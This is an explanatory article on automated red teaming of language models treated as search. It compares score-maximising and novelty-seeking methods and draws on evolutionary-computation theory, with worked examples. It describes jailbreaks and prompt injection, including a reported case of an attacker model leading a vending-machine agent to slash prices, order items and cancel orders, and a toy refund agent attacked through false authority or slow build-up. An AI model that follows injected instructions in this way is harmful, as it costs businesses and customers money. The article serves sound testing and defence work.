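# Objective-driven and novelty-driven search for failures in AI systems

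## Searching for failures, and two ways to miss them

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it for AI as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. For years, testers did this by hand, writing a message to a chatbot, reading the reply and trying again. This is slow and misses some failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse before releasing it in 2016, but took it down within a day after users got it to post racist and sexual tweets.

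*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic loop of automated red teaming, in which one language model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The question-writing model produced half a million questions from a one-line prompt, with no feedback about what worked. The chatbot, which had 280 billion parameters, replied offensively to 3.7% of them, giving 18,444 failures without a human writing any of the questions.

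### The parts of a search

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming research, treats attacking a language model as a search through possible text for prompts that make the model misbehave. The model or agent under test is called the target. A generator produces candidate inputs, from scratch or by editing earlier ones, and a judge scores the target's behavior on each input. A budget caps the number of queries to the target, and a search rule uses the results so far to pick the next candidate.

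The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, an input that gets around the restrictions on what the model will produce. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and reading the result. A tool-using agent built on a language model can search the web, read email, run code or spend money. These abilities expose it to prompt injection, in which text from someone without the authority to give orders overrides the instructions of the developer or user. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if it is in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model at OpenAI to find both kinds of injection, and used it against an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents,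 order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

The judge can be a few lines of code when the failure is easy to check, such as whether the target gave away a PIN. Harm in free text is harder to recognise, so the judge is a classifier or another language model, which raises some false alarms and misses some real harm. Perez and colleagues considered false alarms the lesser problem because a person or a second classifier can remove them later, whereas a judge that misses harmful replies can hide a whole type of failure. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues compared verdicts on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. Human judges agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time.

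The attack success rate is either the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful or, in Wallace and colleagues' version, the share of test cases in which at least one attack works. Neither version measures whether the successful attacks are related to one another.

Query budgets vary widely. Perez and colleagues asked half a million questions. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of search against each model. Wallace and colleagues limited the number of queries per attack, but gave their attacker a lot of information after each one, often including the target's full sequence of actions and feedback from judges. The search rule matters because queries are limited. With unlimited queries, even a generator that produced random text would eventually find every failure.

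### Raising the score, seeking what is new, or both

In the most common kind of search, the tester picks an objective, usually the judge's rating of how harmful a response is, and the search keeps the highest-scoring candidates and makes more like them. Perez and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat behavior that was rewarded. They rewarded the model for questions that drew offensive replies from the chatbot, and the share of questions that did so rose from 3.7% to over 40%. Feedback also helps without training. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries and found that it succeeded more often when it refined one attack using the target's responses than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The gap widened as the number of queries grew.

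A second rule ignores the score and favours candidates that behave differently from those already seen. Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed this rule, called novelty search, in *Abandoning Objectives* for evolutionary computation, which develops solutions through repeated variation and selection. In red teaming, a judge would still have to identify failures, but its ratings would not guide the search.

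A search can also combine an objective with novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, kept the reward for harmful responses and added a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. Samvelyan and colleagues instead used a program that stores prompts in a grid, with one cell for each combination of harm type and attack style. The program compares a new prompt only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre attack of a rare kind can survive even when attacks of a common kind are much better.

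### Reaching no failure, and reaching only one kind

A search that tries to raise a score can miss a failure because steps that raise the score can lead away from the failure. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with the woven finger trap, a toy tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress, but the wearer has to push them together first to get out. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this deception, although the term doesn't imply that anyone intends to deceive.

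A search can also succeed immediately but keep finding attacks from only one family (attacks that work by the same method), leaving other families untested. This narrowing can happen even when the objective is perfectly informative.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose two shops each run a support agent that can issue refunds. A failure is a refund to a customer who isn't owed one. The judge scores every attempt from 0 to 10 by how close the agent came to paying, where 10 means it paid. The attacks fall into three families: false authority, disguised text, and a slow build-up over several messages. Each family has five versions, and one edit turns each version into the next.

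| Attack family | Agent X: scores for versions 1 to 5 | Agent Y: scores for versions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 |
| Disguised text | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Slow build-up | 2, 1, 0, 4, 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 10 |

The tester has 60 queries for each agent. The search tries version 1 of every family, then uses each remaining query to test an edit of its best candidate so far, keeping the edit if the score does not fall. Once the search reaches the last version of a family, it can only reword that version, which leaves the score unchanged.

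Against agent X, the search picks false authority, which has the best opening score, and reaches 5 on its fifth query. It uses the other 55 queries on variants that score no higher, and ends without a success. A working attack exists four edits away from a candidate it tested in its first three queries, but reaching that attack would have meant accepting edits that lowered the score from 2 to 1 and then to 0. Those low-scoring versions are stepping stones, candidates that matter because of what they lead to, and the rule discards them. A larger budget would not help, because the extra queries would also go to false authority.

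Perez and colleagues note that a clean run is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases the tester tried. A tester who knows only that 60 attempts produced no refund therefore can't conclude that agent X is safe in general.

On Agent Y, the search again starts with false authority, but this time the score reaches 10 on the seventh query. The remaining 53 queries are rewordings of that successful attack, and all of them work, so the attack success rate is 90% (54 of 60). Disguised text and slow build-up get only one query each. Either would have led to a refund after four more edits, with the score rising at every step, so the objective was not misleading. The search missed both because, once one attack worked, the objective did not reward finding a different one.

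The usual objective for a reward-trained attacker doesn't reward variety. The attacker maximises E[R(x)], the average reward R over the prompts x that it writes. If three prompts each earn the top reward, an attacker that always writes the same one gets the same average as an attacker that writes all three. Hong and colleagues explain that training then favours repetition because it reinforces the first few successes it finds, and the attacker soon settles into producing those. Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker did much the same, using one word in 78% of its questions.

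Fixing each failure and searching again reduces narrowing to some degree. If the shop fixes agent Y's weakness to false authority, the next run will turn to another family of attacks. Wallace and colleagues built their training around this idea. Their targets learned to resist while the attacker learned to attack, and they saw the attacker move on to new strategies as the targets blocked old ones. But each fix has to block the whole family, or the search will just find another rewording of the same attack. Training the target alongside the attacker is also not enough by itself. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also trained attacker and target in alternation, and attack success rose while the spread among attacks fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting value.

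For agent X, fixing and repeating is no use, because the search has found nothing to fix.

A fix for narrowing may not fix deception. Suppose the tester switches to a grid with one cell per family. The grid finds all three working attacks against agent Y in as few as 15 queries. It still fails against agent X, because version 1 of slow build-up scores 2 and version 2 scores only 1, so version 1 keeps the cell. To keep version 2, the grid would need finer cells, perhaps divided by the number of messages. Novelty search ignores the dip in score but has a similar weakness. If it measures difference only by family, nothing counts as new after three queries. Both methods depend on the descriptor, the set of features that determines whether two candidates count as the same kind.

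Real runs do not always fit one category. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to make a small language model produce toxic text, then repeated the training without the part of the reward that encouraged variety. The second attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of two words, and none of them produced a toxic reply. The outcome alone does not show whether a misleading reward caused this or the training simply broke down.

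### Why a tester has more to worry about than an attacker

An attacker who wants an undeserved refund needs only one attack that works. The run against agent Y finds one, and the two other methods that would have worked as well don't matter until the shop blocks the first. Only the run against agent X is a disappointment. The attacker therefore has good reason to worry about deception and very little reason to worry about narrowing.

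A tester who wants to find every serious failure has to worry about both. Casper and colleagues compare the task to searching "a haystack full of different needles". Hong and colleagues say the ideal method would find all the prompts that draw an unwanted response. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) likewise seek many diverse attacks that work, rather than a single one. Variety matters partly because developers train models on the attacks that red teaming finds, and 54 rewordings of one trick teach a model only about that trick. Untested families of attacks may also contain the worst failure. In the example, every successful attack costs the shop one refund, but a real agent might lose a small sum to one method and a customer database to another.

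A high success rate does not show that a search was thorough, even for the strongest attackers. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task so that a method that finds many variants of the same jailbreak does well on the number of discoveries but fails on coverage. Wallace and colleagues' model found more working attacks than human red-teamers had in the same scenarios, but they acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that the model does not consider.

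## How an objective can mislead a search

Reaching the working attack on agent X required two edits that lowered the score. Since the 1980s, researchers in evolutionary computation have studied searches that fail for this reason, often on problems small enough to work out by hand. They describe each problem as a landscape, which consists of the objective's value for every candidate and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. For example, two prompts might be neighbours if a single edit turns one into the other. A hill climber, which moves only to better neighbours, stops at a local optimum, which is a candidate with no better neighbour.

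### Three definitions of deception

The engineer David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" in 1987 for a weakness of genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, usually strings of 0s and 1s, and copies the higher-scoring ones. It varies the copies by mutation, which flips single bits, and by crossover, which swaps segments between two strings. The usual theory was that the algorithm finds short patterns of bits that score well on average and combines them into longer ones. As Lehman and Stanley summarise Goldberg's definition, a problem is deceptive if the good short patterns don't combine into the best string.

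*Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (Jones and Forrest, 1995) examines how a candidate's score relates to its distance from the goal. The idea came from heuristic search, in which a program estimates how far each option is from the goal and explores the nearest first. *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (Jones, 1995) treats a genetic algorithm's objective as the same kind of estimate. On this view, an objective misleads if scores tend to rise as candidates get further from the goal.

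Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their definition applies even to robots or prompts, where nobody can list the good patterns or measure the distance to an unknown goal.

The looser definition, though, makes deception depend on the algorithm, so the same problem can be deceptive for a hill climber and harmless for a genetic algorithm. It also risks being circular, because if "deceptive" only means that a reasonable search failed, deception can't explain the failure. Lehman and Stanley add that a deceptive objective actively leads the search the wrong way, but that stronger claim needs evidence beyond the failed run. For agent X, the evidence is the full table of scores, which a real tester would not have.

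### A five-bit trap

A small example satisfies all three definitions. The candidates are the 32 strings of five bits, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Writing u for the number of ones, the score is

f = 5 if u = 5, and f = 4 − u otherwise.

| Number of ones | Strings | Score | Bits away from 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
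| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a hill climber starts at 00111, which scores 1, and always moves to its best neighbour. Changing a 0 to a 1 would bring it closer to the goal but cut the score to 0. Changing a 1 to a 0 raises the score to 2, so the climber moves to 00011, then to 00001 with a score of 3, and then to 00000 with a score of 4. That string is as far from the goal as possible, but the climber stops there because all five neighbours score 3.

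The same thing happens from 26 of the 32 starting points. Only the goal itself and the five strings next to it lead to the goal. Guessing at random without repeats would find 11111 in 16.5 tries on average. In a 20-bit version of the trap, a hill climber succeeds from only 21 of about a million starting points.

To apply Goldberg's definition, fix some of the bits and average the score over every way of filling in the rest.

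| Bits fixed | Average score if all fixed bits are 0 | Average score if all fixed bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

Patterns of zeros score higher on average than patterns of ones until all five bits are specified, and 00000 also scores higher than every mixture of zeros and ones. An algorithm that builds a string from its best short patterns will therefore build 00000.

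### Fitness-distance correlation

Jones and Forrest's measure, fitness-distance correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the score f of each candidate and its distance d from the goal:

r = [(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(dᵢ − d̄)] / (σ_f σ_d)

Here n is the number of candidates, f̄ and d̄ are the average score and distance, and σ_f and σ_d are their standard deviations. If the score counts ones, every step towards 11111 raises it by one, so r = −1. For the trap, the average score is 1.6875 and the average distance is 2.5. The numerator is 0.781 and the standard deviations are 1.184 and 1.118, so r is about +0.59. If the goal is excluded, r rises to exactly +1 across the other 31 strings.

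*Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) presents the customary cut-offs of −0.15 and +0.15 as conjectures to test. A problem should be easy if its correlation is below −0.15 and misleading if it is above +0.15. Values in between require checking the full plot of score against distance, because opposite trends can cancel out. Altenberg mentions one problem in which half the candidates have a correlation of +1 and the other half −1, giving an overall correlation of zero.

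An average can also hide a small but important obstacle. The slow build-up attacks on agent X scored 2, 1, 0, 4 and 10. The correlation between score and distance, counted in edits from the last version, is −0.76, which is well inside the "easy" range of Jones and Forrest's measure. Yet a hill climber that starts at version 1 cannot move, because version 2 scores lower, so the family would be deceptive for any search of that kind under Lehman and Stanley's definition.

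A more practical problem is that the formula requires a known goal. In *Hybrid Beamforming for RIS-Aided Communications*, Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured the landscape for tuning a panel that reflects radio signals. They could not check every setting, so they ran a genetic algorithm 100 times and used the best result as a stand-in for the goal. The correlation was −0.14 for a panel of 20 elements and −0.02 for one of 200. If the stand-in is only a local optimum, the correlation measures how well the score leads to that optimum, which may make it look reassuring. A red-teamer who has not yet found a failure has no result to use as a stand-in.

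### The landscape depends on the edits

The trap also depends on the rule that a search can flip only one bit at a time. If it can also flip all five at once, a hill climber starting at 00111 still goes to 00000, but its next move takes it to 11111, which scores higher. It now reaches 11111 from every starting point. The scores are unchanged, but the fitness-distance correlation, with distance counted in moves, falls from +0.59 to +0.09.

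Jones, in *One Operator, One Landscape*, argues that each operator (a way of producing new candidates) has its own landscape, so a search that uses both mutation and crossover moves on two landscapes. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, likewise describe deception as a property of a problem's representation. A different representation could in principle remove it, but finding one is usually intractable.

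Altenberg built an example to show how wrong a measure of search difficulty can be if it ignores the search operator. His score falls as a string switches more often between 0 and 1, and is adjusted so that it has no visible relationship to the number of bits that differ from the goal. A fitness-distance analysis that counts those bits would class the problem as hard. But crossover easily joins long runs of identical bits. A genetic algorithm using only crossover found the goal in all 200 runs on 24-bit strings, and in 41% of runs on 50-bit strings after sampling about a billionth of the possibilities. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers, the correlation between score and distance predicted this success.

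The same applies to prompts. Swapping single words produces a different landscape from having a language model rewrite the whole prompt. For agent X, an edit that made three of the slow build-up changes at once would go straight from version 1 to version 4, which scores higher. The grid with one cell per family, which failed before, would then keep version 4 and reach the refund one edit later.

### Deceptive, flat, rugged and misspecified objectives

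A search can also fail because the objective gives no direction, changes erratically, or measures the wrong thing. Each problem has a different symptom and needs a different remedy.

| Objective | What the tester sees | Measure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Scores improve, then stall short of a failure | Fitness-distance correlation | Keep low-scoring stepping stones, reward novelty, or change the edits |
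| Flat | Almost every candidate gets the same score | Share of neutral steps | Use a finer score, or explore widely |
| Rugged | Small edits make the score jump, and each restart ends somewhere else | Autocorrelation along a random walk | Restart often, accept some losses, or use gentler edits |
| Misspecified | High scores, but no real failure on inspection | Agreement between the score and the true goal | Fix the judge |

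A neutral step is an edit that leaves the score unchanged. A judge that returns only yes or no produces many neutral steps, because every failed attack scores the same. Lehman and Stanley regard this as a defect in the objective, since the score does not show which edits bring an attack closer to success. Drifting across a region of equal scores can help, but they note that a search may still stall for a long time if leaving the region takes an unlikely series of edits.

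Refining the score does not always help, either. If the judge for agent X had recorded only whether the agent paid, the early versions of slow build-up would all have scored 0, and a search that accepts equal scores could have drifted through them to the refund. The 0-to-10 scale made this small flat landscape deceptive. But drifting would be hopeless in a large flat landscape, so a tester may well want the finer scale anyway.

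To measure ruggedness, a researcher takes a random walk, making one random edit after another and recording each score. The autocorrelation is the correlation between scores s steps apart. For a walk with J recorded scores it is

ρ(s) = [1 / (σ_f² (J − s))] Σ (fⱼ − f̄)(fⱼ₊ₛ − f̄),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to J − s. A value near 1 at s = 1 means that neighbours have similar scores, while a value near 0 means that one score says little about the next. Yan and colleagues also calculate a correlation length, −1 / ln|ρ(1)|, which is roughly the number of steps before the resemblance fades. Unlike fitness-distance correlation, neither figure requires a known goal.

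But autocorrelation does not measure direction. On 20-bit strings, a score that counts ones and the 20-bit trap both have an autocorrelation of about 0.90 and a correlation length of about 9.5 steps. Their fitness-distance correlations are −1 and almost exactly +1. A smooth landscape can therefore lead a search to the wrong place without any sign of trouble along the way. (On five bits the goal is one string in 32, enough to pull the trap's autocorrelation down to 0.11.)

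Ruggedness also depends on the edits, since, as Stadler points out, it comes from both the scores and the geometry that the search process gives to the space of candidates. Scores can also vary because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Scoring one prompt repeatedly shows how much of the variation is noise, which a tester can reduce by averaging. Restarts and smaller edits can help with the remaining variation.

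Misspecification is a different problem from the trap, where the goal has the highest score and a perfect search would therefore find it. With a misspecified proxy, even a perfect search would find whatever the judge overrates. Novelty search doesn't solve this, since it would collect many different false alarms.

A judge's overall agreement with human raters can be misleading. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 prompts, of which 100 cause real failures. The judge catches all 100 but also flags 198 of the harmless responses, or 2%. It is right on 98% of the prompts, yet about two-thirds of the attacks it counts as successful are false alarms. A search that optimizes for the judge's score may raise that share by producing more harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. It is more useful to measure agreement on the highest-scoring candidates, because the search keeps those.

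### How much deception matters

In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether deception was the main reason genetic algorithms fail. In *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, Das and Whitley (1991) argued that it was. John Grefenstette argued that the theory of deception relied on the wrong averages. Averages like those for the trap count every string equally, but after a few rounds of selection a population is no longer an even sample of all strings. A pattern with a low average across all strings may therefore do well among those in the population.

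Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, complained that almost all the theory took deception to be the leading cause of difficulty. They designed a 64-bit problem without deception. Its score rewards each completed block of eight ones and adds further rewards as neighbouring blocks combine. A search that flips one bit at a time still has great trouble, because an incomplete block earns nothing. A string with seven ones in every block scores 0, the same as a string of all zeros.

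They also describe a landscape with two equally good peaks. A genetic algorithm samples both at first, then settles on one because of chance fluctuations in its population. Neither peak is misleading, but the search still narrows, as it did with agent Y.

Forrest and Mitchell's main evidence concerns functions that Reiko Tanese devised. Each function adds up 32 terms, and each term is positive or negative depending on whether a chosen set of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. In the experiments that Forrest and Mitchell repeated, each set had eight bits. The genetic algorithm never found the best string in 20 runs, and its best scores averaged 88% of the maximum, while a simple hill climber with restarts reached 95%. Goldberg suspected that the functions contained hidden deception.

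Forrest and Mitchell instead lengthened the strings from 32 bits to 128 but kept the number and size of the terms the same. Each bit then belonged to two terms on average instead of eight, so improving one term was less likely to worsen others. The genetic algorithm now found the best string in 19 of 20 runs, and the hill climber found it in all 20. They also proved that every comparison between short patterns has at least one winner consistent with the best string, which rules out the full deception found in the five-bit trap. The main difficulty was the overlap between terms. Another was that patterns of fewer than eight bits were uninformative, though not misleading.

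The evidence favours Forrest and Mitchell on the general point. Some problems without deception are hard, and some with it are easy, for example when the misleading signal is slight. But part of the dispute was about definitions. Under Whitley's weakest definition, a problem contains deception if the best short pattern conflicts with the best longer one anywhere in the problem. Many difficult problems will meet that condition, so it explains little about why they are difficult. Forrest and Mitchell recommended defining a hard problem by how the algorithm performs on it. Lehman and Stanley later defined deception in much the same way, which creates the risk of circularity.

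These examples are artificial, and a case from image evolution better shows how deception might arise in practice. On the website Picbreeder, users evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, describe a skull that users reached in 74 generations without setting out to make one. When the researchers made the skull the objective for the same underlying algorithm, it failed to reproduce the skull in 20 runs of 30,000 generations each. They argue that the pictures leading to the skull did not look like a skull, so they scored poorly on the objective.

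The users could stop at any appealing picture, while the automated search had to match a particular one, so the comparison doesn't show that people could have found the skull on request. But it does show that a solution can be within easy reach of an algorithm and still be very hard to find by rewarding resemblance to it. A red-teamer's task is closer to finding any appealing picture than to matching a particular one.

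### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Hill climbing works well on the counting landscape but fails on the trap. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method does better than the others on average across all possible problems, provided that none tests the same candidate twice. This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem.

If the 32 five-bit strings receive different scores at random, the score of 00111 gives no information about the score of 00011, so no rule for choosing the next string can beat any other on average. Hill climbing, novelty search and working through the strings in alphabetical order would each need an average of 16.5 tries to find the highest score. A method that does better on some assignments must do worse on others.

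The theorem applies only if shuffling the scores among the candidates would produce an equally likely problem, which is rarely true of real problems. If changing one word in a prompt usually has a modest effect on the response, nearby prompts have related scores and a search can exploit the pattern. The theorem therefore does not imply that all methods are equally good at attacking a given chatbot.

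The theorem also does not favour novelty search over following an objective, because it applies to both. Any advantage for either must come from some feature of the problems being searched, such as smooth scores or a descriptor that separates useful behaviours. When one attack method beats another on ten chatbots, the result is evidence about those chatbots and the judge and set of edits used in the test. The theorem does not cast doubt on that result, but it gives no reason to expect the same ranking on an agent that handles refunds.

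## Novelty search and the maze experiments

In the five-bit trap, the strings closest to the goal have the lowest scores, so a search that keeps high scorers discards them. Novelty search avoids this by rewarding new behaviour rather than high scores. Lehman and Stanley reasoned that new behaviour can be a better sign of a useful stepping stone than a high score is.

### The algorithm

The experimenter first chooses a descriptor, which turns each candidate's behaviour into a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, it might be the coordinates of the spot where the robot stops. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k candidates that behave most like it:

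ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(b(x), b(μᵢ)), summed from i = 1 to k

Here b(x) is the descriptor of x, and μᵢ is its ith nearest neighbour in the current population and the archive. The archive is a lasting record of candidates that were novel when they first appeared. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) reviewed earlier work and found that most studies set k to 15 without testing other values.

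Suppose five robots stop 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. The nearest neighbours of the robot at 10 metres are 7 and 8 metres away, so its novelty is 7.5. The robot at 1 metre has a neighbour 1 metre away on each side, so its novelty is 1. If later robots stop at 9 and 11 metres, the novelty of the robot at 10 metres falls to 1.

Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) reply that novelty depends on where the search has already been and favours no region permanently, whereas an objective describes where the search should go.

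Each generation of the search repeats the same steps:

1. Mutate or recombine the current candidates to make new ones.
2. Run each new candidate and record its descriptor.
3. Calculate every candidate's novelty against the population and the archive.
4. Add a new candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold, ρ_min.
5. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest novelty.

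The threshold for entering the archive usually changes during a run. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, raise it when too many candidates enter and lower it when too few do.

Researchers disagree about what the archive contributes. Lehman and Stanley included it to stop the population from drifting back to behaviours it had already explored. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) that going back is often useful and that the archive can even make it possible. In their view, the archive mainly corrects biases in exploration, which arise partly because equally large changes to candidates can change behaviour by very different amounts. The archive does not always need to be complete. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, novelty search still solved their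 harder maze in all 40 runs.

### How it differs from guessing and from trying everything

Novelty search gives little reward to a candidate that behaves like an earlier one. Because many candidates behave alike, the search does not amount to slowly trying every possibility.

The 20-bit version of the trap has about a million strings, but only 21 possible counts of ones. A simplified novelty search that uses this count as its descriptor flips one random bit of the latest string it kept, and keeps the result only if the count is new. Starting from twenty zeros, where hill climbers get stuck, it reaches twenty ones in about 72 tries on average. Guessing without repeats would take about half a million. The result depends on the descriptor, though. If the descriptor recorded only the first bit, the search would run out of new behaviours after keeping one new string.

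Physical tasks limit behaviour in a similar way. Infinitely many programs can control a two-legged robot, but gravity and the robot's joints restrict how it can move. Lehman and Stanley point out that if the descriptor is where the robot ends up, all programs that take it to the same place count as one behaviour.

Random search doesn't benefit from this in the same way, because it samples programs rather than behaviours, and nearly all random programs for a walking robot make it fall over. According to *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019), novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. An experimenter can't sample that space directly, because they can choose a program but not the behaviour it will produce.

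Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, examined what happens once a search has reached the edges of the behaviour space. They ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on a maze and on a robot arm that pushes a ball. To measure each candidate's potential, they made 5,000 mutated copies of it and recorded how many of 2,500 grid cells the copies reached and how evenly the copies were spread. Both figures rose and stayed high throughout. They attribute this to coverage never being perfectly even, so the search keeps favouring candidates whose offspring can move a long way.

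Uniform sampling is also inefficient when useful behaviours are rare. If only 1% of the possible behaviours are useful, about 99% of the search effort will go to the rest.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal, and a neural network steered it. The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

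The researchers ran NEAT with three rewards. The first was an objective that rose as the robot's final position got closer to the goal. The second was novelty, with the final position as the descriptor. The third was a random score, which served as a control. All other settings were the same, and a robot succeeded if it stopped within five units of the goal.

Both mazes had dead ends that brought the robot close to the goal, but the hard maze required it to go through areas with much lower scores first. In a later test, the researchers removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that the robot could wander outside.

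| Maze | Runs per method | Solved with novelty | Solved with the objective | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, each of which is one robot's attempt at the maze, while objective-driven search needed 56,334. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 20,447 and 48,705, respectively. On the hard maze, the successful novelty search runs took an average of 35,109 evaluations, out of a maximum of 250,000.

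In the hard maze, following the objective worked no better than the random control, which ignored all information about the robots, so the objective gave no useful guidance. NEAT solved the same maze almost every time with a different reward, so the algorithm was not at fault. NEAT also protects unusual networks from competition, so the problem was not a simple lack of variety.

However, the task suited novelty search very well. The goal and the descriptor were both locations, so a search that spread robots evenly through an enclosed maze was likely to send one to the goal. Lehman and Stanley also chose mazes because dead ends make distance a misleading objective. They warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" in general.

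To test whether the result depended on the two hand-drawn mazes, the researchers generated 360 random ones and evolved small programs instead of neural networks. With ten runs per method on each maze, novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-based search or random selection. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes of over 80 steps.

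*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) compared methods on four designed mazes and 60 generated ones, and novelty search again beat objective-driven search. Surprise search, which rewards robots for departing from predicted behaviour rather than past behaviour, was faster still on average. Lehman and Stanley also mention that Goldsby and Cheng applied novelty search to finding hidden bugs in models of software, a use closer to red teaming.

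### Walking robots and evolved pictures

Lehman and Stanley's other experiment used a simulated two-legged robot with 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Distance is a misleading objective here because early robots all fall over. A robot that throws itself forward scores well, while one that starts to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner, even though walking requires rhythm.

Across 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots from objective-based search. The best novelty robot walked 13.7 metres, and the best objective-based robot walked 6.8 metres. About 80% of novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, whereas over 40% of objective-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

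This comparison is less well controlled than the maze one because novelty search had information about timing that the objective lacked. The objective used only the robot's start and end points, while the descriptor recorded its position every second. Lehman and Stanley justify this difference by arguing that adding timing to the objective would have favoured a particular style of walking. Some of novelty search's advantage may still have come from the extra information.

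Evidence against objectives also comes from Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used an automated search to try to reproduce six target pictures. They ran the site's own algorithm 20 times for each picture, rewarding resemblance to the target. One target was a skull, which the search failed to reproduce.

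| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful automated runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The most striking case is the warp, an abstract pattern that evolved on Picbreeder in five generations. With 15 pictures in each generation, users saw at most 75 pictures. Each automated run could test 4.5 million pictures and still failed.

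Woolley and Stanley tested whether a poor measure of resemblance explained the failures. They gave the search the correct network structure for the simple pattern, leaving only five numbers to tune, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. The measure could therefore guide a search that was already close. They argue that a more accurate measure would make the harder cases worse, because it would penalise early pictures that look nothing like the target. The ancestors of the eye picture, for example, did not resemble an eye for about the first seven generations.

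Even in the successful runs, the networks evolved for the crescent had 26 connections on average, while the original had seven. Woolley and Stanley suggest that rewarding resemblance led the search to fix one part of the picture at a time instead of finding a simple structure for the whole.

But this study does not show that novelty search would have found the pictures. People chose the original pictures for their appeal, which is a much more selective criterion than novelty. In later work, Woolley and Stanley acknowledged that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and combined it with human judgement about which candidates were promising.

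### When there is too much to explore

In the maze without outer walls, novelty search could keep rewarding robots for stopping at slightly different points in the empty space outside, which didn't require them to learn to get around walls. Inside a closed maze, robots could reach new places only by learning to navigate.

Gomes and colleagues estimate that, in their versions of these mazes, about 30% of the area is irrelevant to reaching the goal in the enclosed hard maze and 99.5% in the open maze. Sampling the space evenly therefore works tolerably well in the enclosed maze but fails in the open one.

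Objective-driven search solved the problem in only two of 100 runs, which was not significantly different from novelty search's five. A failure of novelty search is therefore not in itself a reason to go back to objective-driven search.

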